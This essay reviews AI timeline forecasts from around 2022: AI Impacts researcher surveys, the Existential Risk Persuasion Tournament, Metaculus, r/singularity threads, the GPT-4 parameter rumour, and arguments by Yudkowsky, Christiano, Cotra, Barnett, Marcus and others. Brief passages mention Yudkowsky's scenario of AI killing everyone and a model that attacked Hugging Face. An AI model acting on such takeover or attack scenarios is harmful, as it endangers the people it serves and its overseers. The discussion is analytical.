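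The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Each person gave three combinations of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves, and found that the average reached 50 percent in 2059, 37 years away. In the previous survey, in 2016, the date was 2061, so it had moved only two years earlier despite six years of progress that included GPT-3.

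The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that respondents asked when HLMI would reach given probabilities put it 29 years away, while those asked how probable it would be within fixed numbers of years put it 46 years away. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get its headline figure, though nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

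The difference was even larger when respondents considered occupations instead of tasks. The survey team defined "full automation of labour" as the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2022 estimate was 2164, a century after the estimate for HLMI, and AI Impacts did not include these answers in its headline date. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events should be close together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) suggests that people may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations, or considered when employers would adopt the machines. Considering particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, may also have made full automation seem more distant.

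### The researchers' views on an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also asked three questions directly about takeoff. For two of them, respondents had to assume that HLMI existed and estimate what would happen next.

| Event after HLMI | Median probability within 2 years | Median probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
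| Machines become vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Only one of these medians had changed since 2016, when respondents gave a 50 percent chance of vastly better machines within 30 years. The typical researcher gave a takeoff within two years a 10 percent chance, and so considered it possible but unlikely. Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days, would account for only part of that 10 percent.

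The 10 percent figure probably overstates the chance researchers gave to a rapid rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence, because of two details in the question's wording. The starting point is HLMI, when machines already beat people at every task, and much of what others call takeoff might have happened by then. The end point is also easier to reach than superintelligence, because the question defined "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. An AI no cleverer than HLMI that ran at a hundredth of the cost might qualify.

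In the remaining question, respondents considered a version of Good's argument, which says that if AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. Twenty percent thought the argument quite unlikely to be broadly correct, 26 percent unlikely, 21 percent about even, 26 percent likely and 7 percent quite likely. In total, 54 percent gave it at least about an even chance, compared with 51 percent in 2016. Respondents were far more receptive than the universities where Chalmers had found the argument dismissed in 2010, although they considered it only briefly for the survey and may not have studied it.

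Respondents' estimates of what drives AI progress roughly indicate how strong the feedback might be. The median respondent thought that halving research effort over the past decade would have reduced progress by only 25 percent. If progress is proportional to a fixed power of effort, multiplying effort by ten would make progress about 2.6 times faster, and making progress ten times faster would require roughly 260 times the effort. Copies of an AI researcher might supply that much effort if they were cheap to run. But the median respondent also thought that a much slower fall in hardware prices would have reduced recent progress by 60 percent, so the copies might achieve far less without more computing power. When Grace and colleagues repeated these questions, they found suspiciously many answers of 0 and 100 percent and thought some people had misunderstood the questions.

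### The shift by the 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The starting date for HLMI is 2060 rather than 2059 because Grace and colleagues had slightly changed their code and data cleaning. They found that including the extra venues had little effect.

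ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, and the researchers' views on AI as a whole changed much more than their views on particular tasks. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Someone who now expects HLMI 13 years sooner would normally expect at least some of the tasks leading to it several years sooner too. The respondents may have changed their general impression of AI without working through what it implied.

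The wording of the question also still affected the answers. In 2023, people asked to name years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both estimates were shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years, but the size of the shift depends on which group's estimate is used.

### How the researchers' predictions turned out

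HLMI is too far away to score, but in 2023 Alexander checked the 2022 survey's forecasts for 32 nearer milestones. AI had achieved nine of them. All nine came earlier than the researchers' median forecast, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of happening by then. ChatGPT was the first to achieve five of them, about three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median forecasts for those five had been between four and ten years.

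AI had already reached some of the milestones. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that level of play in 2027. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, which it had been able to do since 2021. The survey's organisers had left these questions in to keep the list identical to the one from 2016. Questions about past achievements may have confused respondents, but that can't explain the errors about ChatGPT.

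By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents had done much better on the same list, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. He suspects that they were partly lucky. Many people may give an interval that sounds reasonable, such as a few years for something that seems fairly easy, no matter what year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept the same interval, and not at all if they had kept the same date. The predicted date for HLMI moved slightly earlier.

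Alexander admits that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective, and a check after one year can find only the predictions that were too late, because predictions that were too early take longer to fail. Even so, the researchers clearly didn't know in the summer of 2022 how close language models were to gaining several abilities.

Professional forecasters had made a similar mistake a year earlier. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had paid them to predict scores on three AI benchmarks over five years, and at first he thought their forecasts were too aggressive. 80,000 Hours reported that after one year, progress was ahead of the forecasts on all three. The best score on a set of difficult school mathematics problems rose from 7 to 50 percent, more improvement than the forecasters had expected in five years.

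### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams and wrote explanations. They could earn prizes for persuading others to make better forecasts. For events too distant to wait for, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled participants.

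Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* says that participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. To count as "advanced AI" in the tournament, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours. These criteria were close to those of the stricter Metaculus question, with the Atari game in place of the model car.

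| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |

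Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and as few as five AI experts answered the others, so the experts' figures could have been considerably different if a few other people had taken part.

The teams' explanations are useful because most Metaculus forecasts come without any. People who expected AI sooner cited recent progress and the possibility that scaling would continue to work. People who expected it later said this gave too much weight to a few years of good progress. They thought AI might need new breakthroughs or run short of training data, and that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. Some said generalisation was difficult, and others cited Gato as a counterexample. Participants also noted the failed predictions of Kurzweil and others, and suspected that Metaculus forecasts were too optimistic about AI.

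The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 percent during the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35 percent. The superforecasters may have converged because their discussions led them to the best arguments, but reciprocal scoring also gave them a reason to bring their forecasts closer together.

The growth forecast is more informative about takeoff than any of the date forecasts. Both of Christiano's takeoffs require at least one year of economic growth above 15 percent. The median superforecaster gave that less than a 3 percent chance of happening before 2100, though experts gave it a much higher chance. Most superforecasters were closer to the "no takeoff" position than to either Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. Their growth forecast does not rule out Yudkowsky's main scenario, in which AI kills everyone before growth can rise.

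A follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 makes all these answers look less reliable. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070, with AGI meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. They gave growth above 15 percent a 3.8 percent chance by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100, which is inconsistent because the longer period includes the shorter one. AI experts were even less consistent, with 15 percent by 2070 and 5 percent by 2100. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy, and Hadshar concludes that it's unclear how much the tournament reveals about the arrival of AI.

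Forecasters with strong records also disagreed. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31 percent chance by 2030. It defined AGI as an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against one of the most capable 5 percent of people, with experts available to help that person. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by the same year that AGI existed. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, and Bostrom might apply a stricter standard than Samotsvety's, but those differences probably don't explain all of the gap.

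Later results suggest that superforecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared outcomes with forecasts from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up later. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts less so, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

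Those forecasts date from 2025, so their accuracy doesn't directly show how accurate the 2022 tournament's forecasts were. Some of the forecasts Todd is grading are also his own, though he counts his misses. The cautious forecasters have done better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared. The superforecasters of 2022 may have been wrong about how quickly AI would improve and may still prove right about economic growth, at least for the next few years.

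### Who expected what by when

The table gives the main forecasts as they stood in 2022. Each date is the year by which the group gave the event a 50 percent chance, unless the table shows another probability.

| Group | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 31 October | One system passes the weaker tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | 31 October | One system passes the stricter tests, including the model car | 2040 |
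| Tournament experts | 31 October | One system passes the tournament's tests | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 31 October | One system passes the tournament's tests | 2060 |
| Tournament superforecasters | November to February 2023 | Cheap AI fully replaces human labour, or has an equal effect | 13% by 2070 |
| AI researchers | June to August | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2059 |
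| AI researchers | June to August | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 |

Most of the differences between rows can't be read as disagreements about AI, because the questions, assumptions and respondents also differed. The same person could accept both 2028 for an AI that passes a school exam and explores an Atari game, and 2059 for one that outperforms every human worker at every task. The researchers also had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, whereas tournament participants explicitly considered wars, recessions and deliberate slowdowns. Metaculus users chose to answer, researchers responded to an email, and superforecasters spent months debating with their teammates, so the groups differed in both expertise and effort.

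The stricter Metaculus question and the tournament offer the best comparison, because both forecasts date from 31 October 2022 and use mostly the same tests. Hadshar judges the tournament's version to be somewhat easier, since it doesn't require a robot. Yet Metaculus users expected AI to pass the harder set of tests in 2040, while superforecasters expected it to take until 2060 to pass the easier set, so the 20-year gap reflects a real disagreement about how fast AI would improve.

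## What r/singularity users wrote in November 2022

Unlike the Metaculus users, researchers and superforecasters who answered set questions in 2022, people on r/singularity wrote whatever they liked. Their comments make poor statistics, but they include reasons and changes of mind that a median leaves out. A University of Stuttgart server holds copies of two threads from November 2022, one in which ryusan8989 asked what people expected of 2023 and another in which users discussed when the singularity would come.

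The copies have no dates, but people in the 2023 thread mentioned recent news. One wrote that Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days. Meta withdrew it on 17 November. Another said that President Biden had spoken to China's leader, Xi Jinping, "last week", and they had met on 14 November. Reddit numbers comments in the order people post them, and every number in the singularity thread falls between the lowest and highest in the 2023 thread. Both discussions therefore took place around 20 November, and nobody in either mentioned ChatGPT, which came out on the 30th.

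### The dates users gave

About 90 accounts posted in the two threads, five of them in both. The table lists everyone who said when AGI or the singularity would arrive, except those who were obviously joking, such as one who predicted that AGI would come out on 1 January 2023 "much to everyone's surprise".

| Commenter | AGI | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted that scaling was enough, but considered what would follow if it was | End of 2023, if scaling is enough | |
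| Expected GPT-5 during 2023 | 2024 | |
| Used the criteria of Metaculus's weak question | By 2025 | |
| Had only recently begun to follow AI closely | 2025–2027 | |
| Expected a new economy in 2029 | 2026 | |
| Hoped to move the date even earlier | Decent chance by 2026–2028, surely by 2030 | |
| Had previously thought 2045 plausible | By 2030 | |
| Expected AGI to take over the running of society | 2027–2030 | 2036 at the latest |
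| Thought others were misreading recent progress | 2030–2040 | 2045–2055, if ever |
| Gave no reason | Towards the end of the century or later | |
| Pointed to AI art | | By 2026 |
| Had previously thought 2040 possible | | About 2033 |
| Joked about a debit card | | Probably after 2027 |
| Compared AI to a child learning to talk | | Already happening |
| Made a pun on "singularity" and "plurality" | | Never |

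Nine people gave an unconditional date for AGI, and their answers ranged from 2024 to the end of the century or later. If we use the last year of each range, the median is 2030, ten years earlier than the median for the stricter Metaculus question at the time. Seven of the nine expected AGI by 2030. But people with no idea when AGI will arrive have little reason to post a date, so the median doesn't represent even r/singularity as a whole.

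They also had different events in mind. The person who expected the singularity by 2026 defined it as the point at which no human can do any task better than a computer, which is close to what AI Impacts called HLMI. The person who chose 2045 to 2055 meant something far larger, with every innovation arriving "everywhere, all at once". The person who chose 2033 didn't name an event, and appears in the singularity column only because the thread was about the singularity. Some users also predicted a "proto-AGI" in 2023 or 2025 without saying what it could do.

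Nobody in either thread wrote "fast takeoff" or "hard takeoff". The closest phrase was a passing reference to "the AGI that takes off". Only two people dated both AGI and the singularity, one placing them 15 years apart and the other up to nine. The user who expected AGI in 2026 predicted that it would become a public service or open source in 2027, spread to robotics and other industries in 2028, and produce a new economy in 2029. All of these would be soft takeoffs in LessWrong's terms if the singularity or the new economy marked the end of the process. The person who expected the singularity by 2026 described something like a fast takeoff, in which AI starts to help with research and causes a "burst" of technology, but gave no duration.

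### Why many of them expected AGI soon

Image generators had surprised even people who followed AI closely. One forecaster in the 2023 thread had been waiting for DALL-E 2 but said the explosion of similar models had come "out of left field". Another found the whole year "suspicious", with too many advances that worked too well. This person argued that if AI was already speeding up its own development, progress should keep accelerating. A third agreed and said 2023 should then bring even more profound advances than 2022. This commenter was one of the few to say what would show them to be wrong: if 2023 didn't bring those advances, "we've got something wrong in our thinking".

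The user who expected the singularity by 2026 drew a different lesson from AI art. The user argued that artists asked in 2016 would have said a computer could never make art, so people who doubted AGI would probably turn out to be wrong too. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will never do something, but not a reason to expect the singularity by 2026 rather than by 2046.

Several people described how far their own expectations had moved:

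- One had thought at the start of 2022 that the singularity was 30 to 40 years away, and by November expected AGI in 2025 to 2027.
- Another had considered 2045 far enough away to be plausible for AGI. After "this past year", this person expected it by 2030, and had stopped making predictions because things kept moving faster than expected.
- A third had thought 2040 possible in 2019 and now said 2033.

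The first of these changes is the largest but also the hardest to interpret, because the singularity and AGI are different events and the commenter admitted to not having been "as clued into AI progress" before. Some of the change came from catching up on several years of news, and the commenter expected to have a different view again within a couple of months.

A frequent commenter in the 2023 thread had made a more formal argument a few days earlier, in Singularian2501's *AGI Content / reasons for short timelines*. The commenter thought that each future year would bring at least as much progress as 2022, and that AGI was less than seven years away at 2022's pace. The commenter concluded that it was "mathematically impossible" for seven more years to pass without AGI. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise was a guess, because nobody could measure how much progress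 was still needed.

That exchange also shows how claims about experts became stronger as people repeated them. One user had suggested trusting the people who build advanced AI. Someone replied that many at OpenAI and DeepMind expected AGI by 2030, and that Altman seemed to expect it "any day now". The user who had made the seven-year argument took this to mean that Altman might expect AGI in 2023. Two months later, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI had no AGI and that people who expected one would be disappointed.

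Others hoped for a larger version of Gato. One user, in a long list of predictions for 2023, expected DeepMind to release one that would confirm that "scale is all we need". Another replied that AGI would then arrive by the end of 2023, but doubted the premise. Both thought such an AGI might have no desires of its own but might still speed up technology, because people could supply the goals and the machine could solve the problems. On this view, an AI could contribute to a takeoff without acting independently.

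### One user's arithmetic for the feedback loop

The commenter who found 2022 suspicious also tried to calculate how much AI was speeding up AI research, an effect they called "singularity feedback". They gave three examples: software that automates parts of machine learning, the transformer, and circuit boards built for AI. Each helps researchers build better AI and might also become part of an eventual AGI. Investment adds a second kind of feedback, because companies spend more as AGI appears closer and more profitable.

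A recession seemed likely in 2023, so the commenter compared the feedback with a possible cut in funding:

progress = gain from feedback × funding

If funding falls to a quarter, feedback must make research four times faster to keep progress at its normal rate. A doubling would leave progress at half the normal rate (2 × ¼ = ½). A tenfold speedup would raise it to 2½ times normal (10 × ¼ = 2½), and the commenter said the cut would then be meaningless.

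The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to funding. If each halving of effort instead reduces progress by only 25 percent, as the AI Impacts respondents estimated, two halvings would leave about 56 percent of normal progress (0.75 × 0.75). A twofold gain would raise this to 113 percent, so AI would advance slightly faster than normal despite the cut. The comparison is rough because funding also pays for computing power, which the researchers considered separately.

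A fixed gain can't produce a takeoff by itself, because research at twice the normal speed still moves at a steady rate. The commenter expected the gain to keep rising until energy and the speed of computers limited it. If it doubled every year, from 2 to 4 to 8, a permanent cut to a quarter of normal funding would delay each level of progress by only two years under the commenter's formula. The gain's growth rate would then matter much more than its size in 2022, and the commenter had no figures for either.

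Another user doubted that a recession would lead to any cuts, because the heads of AI companies wanted to spend heavily and had the money. The commenter replied that Intel and Amazon had laid off AI and robotics staff and that the self-driving car company Argo AI had closed, although the AI company Hugging Face had raised money at a very high valuation.

### The doubters and the votes

The debit-card joke came from a sceptic who thought a card with five years left would probably expire before the singularity arrived. The sceptic accepted that human-level AI might come one day but called it a kind of fanaticism to believe that everything would change instantly. They argued that change after AGI would be gradual because gradual change is in humanity's best interest. The argument is weak because many things happen that are not in humanity's interest, and companies competing to use AGI might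 have strong reasons to hurry. An opponent asked what evidence would persuade the sceptic that the singularity was near, and said that someone who couldn't answer was a cynic rather than a sceptic.

The user who expected AGI between 2030 and 2040 made a better objection. They argued that researchers were quickly collecting the easy gains from a new method, language models, and that other users were mistaking this burst for a lasting trend. Both sides could accept the same record of progress in 2022 and still disagree, because a new method that runs out of easy gains can look like a self-accelerating process for the first few years.

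In the thread about 2023, another doubter expected more impressive results in laboratories but thought the year would be much like 2022 for the average person. Someone else predicted "gradual tiny steps" and expected the end of 2023 to look much like the end of 2022. A user replied that slow years belonged to the 2010s and that AI art and video had already changed enormously since January.

Users generally upvoted excited comments, though not always. The comment about average people scored 24, which was fairly high for this thread, and the New Year's Day joke about AGI scored 25. A user who argued that language models only repeat their training data, and that scaling would not produce AGI, got 3. A reply suggesting that this person had paid no attention since 2014 got 4. The lowest score in the thread, −4, went to a prediction that things would stay "pretty much the same". A theory that AI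 became sentient in 2012 and invented Bitcoin to get more computing power scored −3.

Reddit scores are also a poor measure of agreement because early comments have longer to collect votes. The New Year's Day joke was the first surviving comment in the thread, and the top-scoring prediction, about GPT-4, was the second. The copy of that thread records the votes at one moment and omits comments that users had already deleted. The copy of the singularity thread has no scores. No copies of the subreddit's official prediction threads for 2022 and 2023 have been found. They would allow a better comparison because many users answered the same question at the same time of year.

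Reddit users also risk nothing by making a prediction. The trauma nurse who started the 2023 thread hoped to live one day as an uploaded mind, but was still paying into a retirement fund and said, "I live my life as if it won't happen." The nurse often saw young people die and wanted to make the most of life. Several users in the singularity thread were looking forward to virtual worlds indistinguishable from reality, so an early date was also good news for them. One called these worlds the main appeal for many people on the subreddit.

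### The GPT-4 rumours

The highest-scoring comment in the 2023 thread, with 102 votes, was a prediction that GPT-4 would be the biggest thing in AI that year. One user expected it to have a layer of symbolic logic for carrying ideas from one subject to another, while another expected it to perform about as well as GPT-3 with much less computation. In the singularity thread, someone suggested, perhaps as satire, that people would simply ask GPT-4 how to build the best fusion reactor. Someone replied that GPT-4 would be a text generator, not a problem-solving AGI. But the person who expected the singularity by 2026 argued that people choose their words for intelligent reasons, so a model that copies the patterns in their writing indirectly copies their logic.

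The best-known rumour was that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as GPT-3. It came from Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, who told Wired in August 2021 that he had heard the figure from OpenAI (*A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*). He added that the model would not be ready "for several years".

The technology writer Alberto Romero repeated the number in a headline the following month. Altman soon denied it at an online meetup, but he had asked people not to publish what he said. The Decoder put the audience at about 250, mostly from LessWrong, so the denial at first reached far fewer people than the rumour. Romero published a correction in April 2022. In *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, he later admitted presenting a second-hand estimate as a fact and shortening Feldman's "several years" to "a few".

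Some people drew conclusions about AGI from the rumour. A user on OpenAI's forum wrote in *Rumor: GPT-4 to be 500x larger, available in a few years* that, if the rumour was true, people could expect AGI or superhuman intelligence within a few years. The user apparently gave the rumour more weight than their own calculations, which they said kept giving 2040 as the year when computers would match human brains.

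Nobody repeated the 100 trillion figure in the two r/singularity threads. The only person who discussed GPT-4's size thought it had fewer parameters than GPT-3, or perhaps the same number, and that OpenAI was concentrating on better training. The discussion in these threads was more cautious on this point than some posts that later reached millions of people on Twitter.

The rumour spread furthest after ChatGPT made people curious about what would come next. A post on 11 January 2023, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, promised that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" and repeated the figure of 100 trillion parameters. According to Futurism, Altman called this "complete bullshit". In the same interview, published on LessWrong as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that people were "begging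 to be disappointed and they will be". Futurism wondered whether he was lowering expectations to avoid controversy. He had already denied the parameter count in 2021, long before the rumour went viral, though he did have a reason to lower expectations.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Altman called it "still flawed, still limited" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI kept the model's size secret, mainly because of competition, according to its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. But Jakub Pachocki, who worked on GPT-4, partly attributed its better accuracy to its increased size (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). The guess that GPT-4 would be no larger than GPT-3 was therefore probably wrong too.

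### How the predictions turned out

One user came close on the timing of GPT-4, predicting the first quarter of 2023, while another complained of delays and suggested the end of 2024. Romero (2022), in *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley*, had reported on 11 November that OpenAI would probably release it between December and February, so the first user's forecast relied on news that was already circulating. The table compares some of the predictions for 2023 with what happened.

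| Prediction | Votes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A larger Gato will show that scaling is enough | 47 | DeepMind released no larger Gato |
| GPT-4 will come out in the first quarter | 30 | It came out on 14 March |
| Major advances will remain out of the average person's reach | 24 | ChatGPT came out within two weeks, free to the public |
| GPT-5 will come out by the end of the year | 5 | It came out in August 2025 |
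| GPT-4 and its rivals will combine text, sound and images | 3 | GPT-4 accepted images at launch but produced only text |
| AI will solve every International Mathematical Olympiad problem | 2 | No AI did so in 2023 |

The prediction about average people was only half wrong. Kahn wrote in March 2023 that ChatGPT had reached hundreds of millions of people, so they could use the new technology. But someone could try a chatbot and still feel that the year was otherwise much like the one before. Many other predictions are too vague to grade. In two comments with 56 votes each, users predicted big improvements in video and 3D models, and image generators that had hands "figured out", but didn't say how good the results had to be.

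The earliest dates for AGI have also passed. The person who chose 2024 expected AGI within a year of GPT-5, which arrived almost two years later than predicted. In January 2025 rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and Altman again had to deny them, saying that OpenAI was not about to deploy AGI, "nor have we built it" (Fortune, 2025). The user who relied on Metaculus's weak criteria was wrong too, since that question is still open.

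The forecast of a singularity within four years expires in November 2026. Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, responded to Altman's claim that the singularity had already come. They argued that a language model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. This rules out a model that becomes more intelligent as it works, but not one that helps engineers build its successor. It also doesn't settle the Reddit forecast, which required only that computers do every task at least as well as people. AI would have to meet that very demanding standard within weeks. Most of the other AGI dates in the threads fall between 2026 and 2040, so it is too early to count them as wrong.

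## What essayists, researchers and critics argued and bet in 2022

In 2022, essayists, researchers and critics wrote thousands of words about why they expected AGI soon, late or at no predictable date, and several of them offered bets. Because they explained what they were relying on, their arguments are easier to compare with later events than Reddit posts that gave only a year.

### The case for short timelines

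The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for essays on its AI forecasts. In September, a pseudonymous writer posted an essay on the EA Forum that estimated AGI would arrive around 2030. The writer used "AGI" to mean AI capable enough to threaten humanity's survival if people misused it or it had the wrong aims.

The essayist's main premise was that researchers had captured too much of intelligence with too little effort. GPT-3 wrote stories and working code even though it was limited to a fixed amount of computation for each token. The essayist reasoned that less restricted designs should do far more, and that few people had looked for them yet. Progress didn't seem to depend on transformers either, since an older kind of network without attention could apparently match them at similar sizes, so other lines of research could take over if one stalled.

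The essayist was also over 90 percent confident that existing hardware was enough for AGI, given the right software. The chip company Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had grown 25-fold, from $151 million in mid-2016 to $3.8 billion in mid-2022. The essayist roughly estimated that a thousand of its A100 chips could train GPT-3 in about a month, and that Nvidia was selling at least 3,000 of them a day.

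The essayist also argued that someone who said "2080" in 2022 had either expected a far later date before GPT-3 or had not been surprised by anything since. The essayist's own forecast had moved from the 2080s to about 2050 after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a Go champion, and then to 2030. Comparing forecasts with past surprises is a useful check on whether a person's forecasts are consistent. But people don't learn how hard the remaining problems are by finding out that they underestimated how well AI would write.

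One LessWrong user thought arguments like this overlooked where large models got their ability. In this user's view, the models were burning through the "fossilized" intelligence on the internet as the Industrial Revolution burned coal. The user expected a last slump in AI around 2030, but still expected a singularity in about 2040. The essayist replied that nobody had tried very hard to use less data before Chinchilla showed that data mattered, and that people learn to reason from far less text than a language model needs.

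Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, had worked on Gato. On 14 May, two days after Gato came out, he responded on Twitter to an article that doubted DeepMind would ever reach AGI: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He gave no date for AGI. He also listed what still needed work, including memory, efficiency, safety and new kinds of data. Several of those are research problems that a larger budget doesn't automatically solve.

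Yudkowsky didn't give a date in his 2022 posts either. On 1 April, in a post labelled April Fools' but apparently serious, he wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive and that his institute would try to help it die with slightly more dignity. In June he published a long list of reasons, the central one being that developers must get the first dangerously powerful AI right on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He also expected AI's abilities to grow fast enough to break many safety methods at once. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a computer can simulate it perfectly, so the example is weaker evidence about abilities that require slow experiments in the real world.

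Christiano replied later that month. He agreed with much of the list, including the danger, but thought Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. In Christiano's view, developers may get only one try at the first AI that could overpower everyone, but they can still learn a lot from weaker systems that fail in less deadly ways.

### Cotra's and Barnett's revised dates

In August Cotra published a two-year update to her forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. Much of the change came from picturing an easier target, because she now thought AI that automated AI research would be enough to bring about the wider transformation. She also thought developers might be able to train such AI without making it practise very long tasks. Her forecast therefore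 moved partly because she expected AI to speed up AI research, and only partly because of the systems of 2022.

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, had become known in 2022 for doubting short timelines. In December, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI and a mode, or most likely year, of around 2035. The median was about 12 years later because his forecast had a long tail of late dates, which allowed for wars and other disasters, governments slowing AI down, and a 15 percent chance that he and others were fundamentally wrong. Setting those possibilities aside, he leaned weakly toward a date before 2039.

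His definition required world output to grow by more than 30 percent in a year, measured from its previous peak, or something equally significant to happen. He thought AI could be general and dangerous well before either happened.

Barnett had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin everything after it. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that such reasoning was no harder than other problems they were already solving. He said that ChatGPT had mainly corrected his ignorance of what GPT-3 could do. He had also built a forecasting model that gave 2037, and decided to trust it more than his intuition. He had seen almost everyone else move towards earlier dates too, and he gave that some weight even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

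Barnett cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from 20 years to between three and ten. Readers disagreed about whether even the shorter delay was realistic. One pointed out that if the effective computing power available for AI more than doubles each year, a tax that doubles the price of chips delays developers by only months. Another saw at least a 10 percent chance of controls that would cut the largest developers' computing power by more than 99 percent. A hundredfold cut undoes between six and seven doublings, so at one doubling a year it would set developers back six or seven years, which is within Barnett's range.

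Another reader thought regulation would mostly stop companies from replacing workers with AI, but would do much less to stop them from building dangerous AI. Most of the economy might then still run on human labour when dangerous AI arrived. In that case, Barnett's growth-based date would be late, but that would not be reassuring.

### The critics and the replies to them

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He argued that neural networks are good at tasks where rough answers are acceptable and bad at tasks where errors have serious consequences. He also argued that the scaling curves measured how well a model predicted words rather than how well it understood them, and that nothing guaranteed the curves would continue. He suspected that scaling was already close to diminishing returns. He wanted hybrid systems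 that combine neural networks with symbols, the explicit variables and rules used in older AI and ordinary programming.

Alexander answered in June that Marcus's examples counted against him, because newer models got many of the questions right that Marcus had published as failures of earlier models. Marcus replied that fixing particular errors did not amount to understanding, since new errors were easy to find.

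Neither man could settle this with examples, as two questions that readers tried in the comments on *Updating my AI timelines* show. In the first, a slow policeman chases a fast thief, slips on some oil and loses him. An OpenAI model from before ChatGPT wrongly wrote that the policeman would have caught the thief without the oil. In the second, two people throw rocks at a window, and the question is whether the window would have shattered if only one of them had thrown. The same model often got this wrong, but ChatGPT answered it well. When someone later tried both questions on several models, three OpenAI models got the window question right and the policeman question wrong.

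Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the excitement about Gato a few days after de Freitas's tweet. He thought that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, and that some fundamental concepts were still missing. A few of them might be found soon, he wrote, but nobody knew how many there were, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. His main example was that machines could not learn, as babies do, how the world works. The September essayist challenged sceptics to say where the hard problems are and to predict what AI will fail to do because of them. LeCun had done the first part, but he did not name a test in his post that AI would still fail in a given year.

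The roboticist Rodney Brooks did supply dates. He had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, accepted that something was going on with large language models, but "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine". He compared the public's reaction to the one that greeted Eliza, a simple chatbot of 1966 that ran in a few kilobytes of memory. His predictions included:

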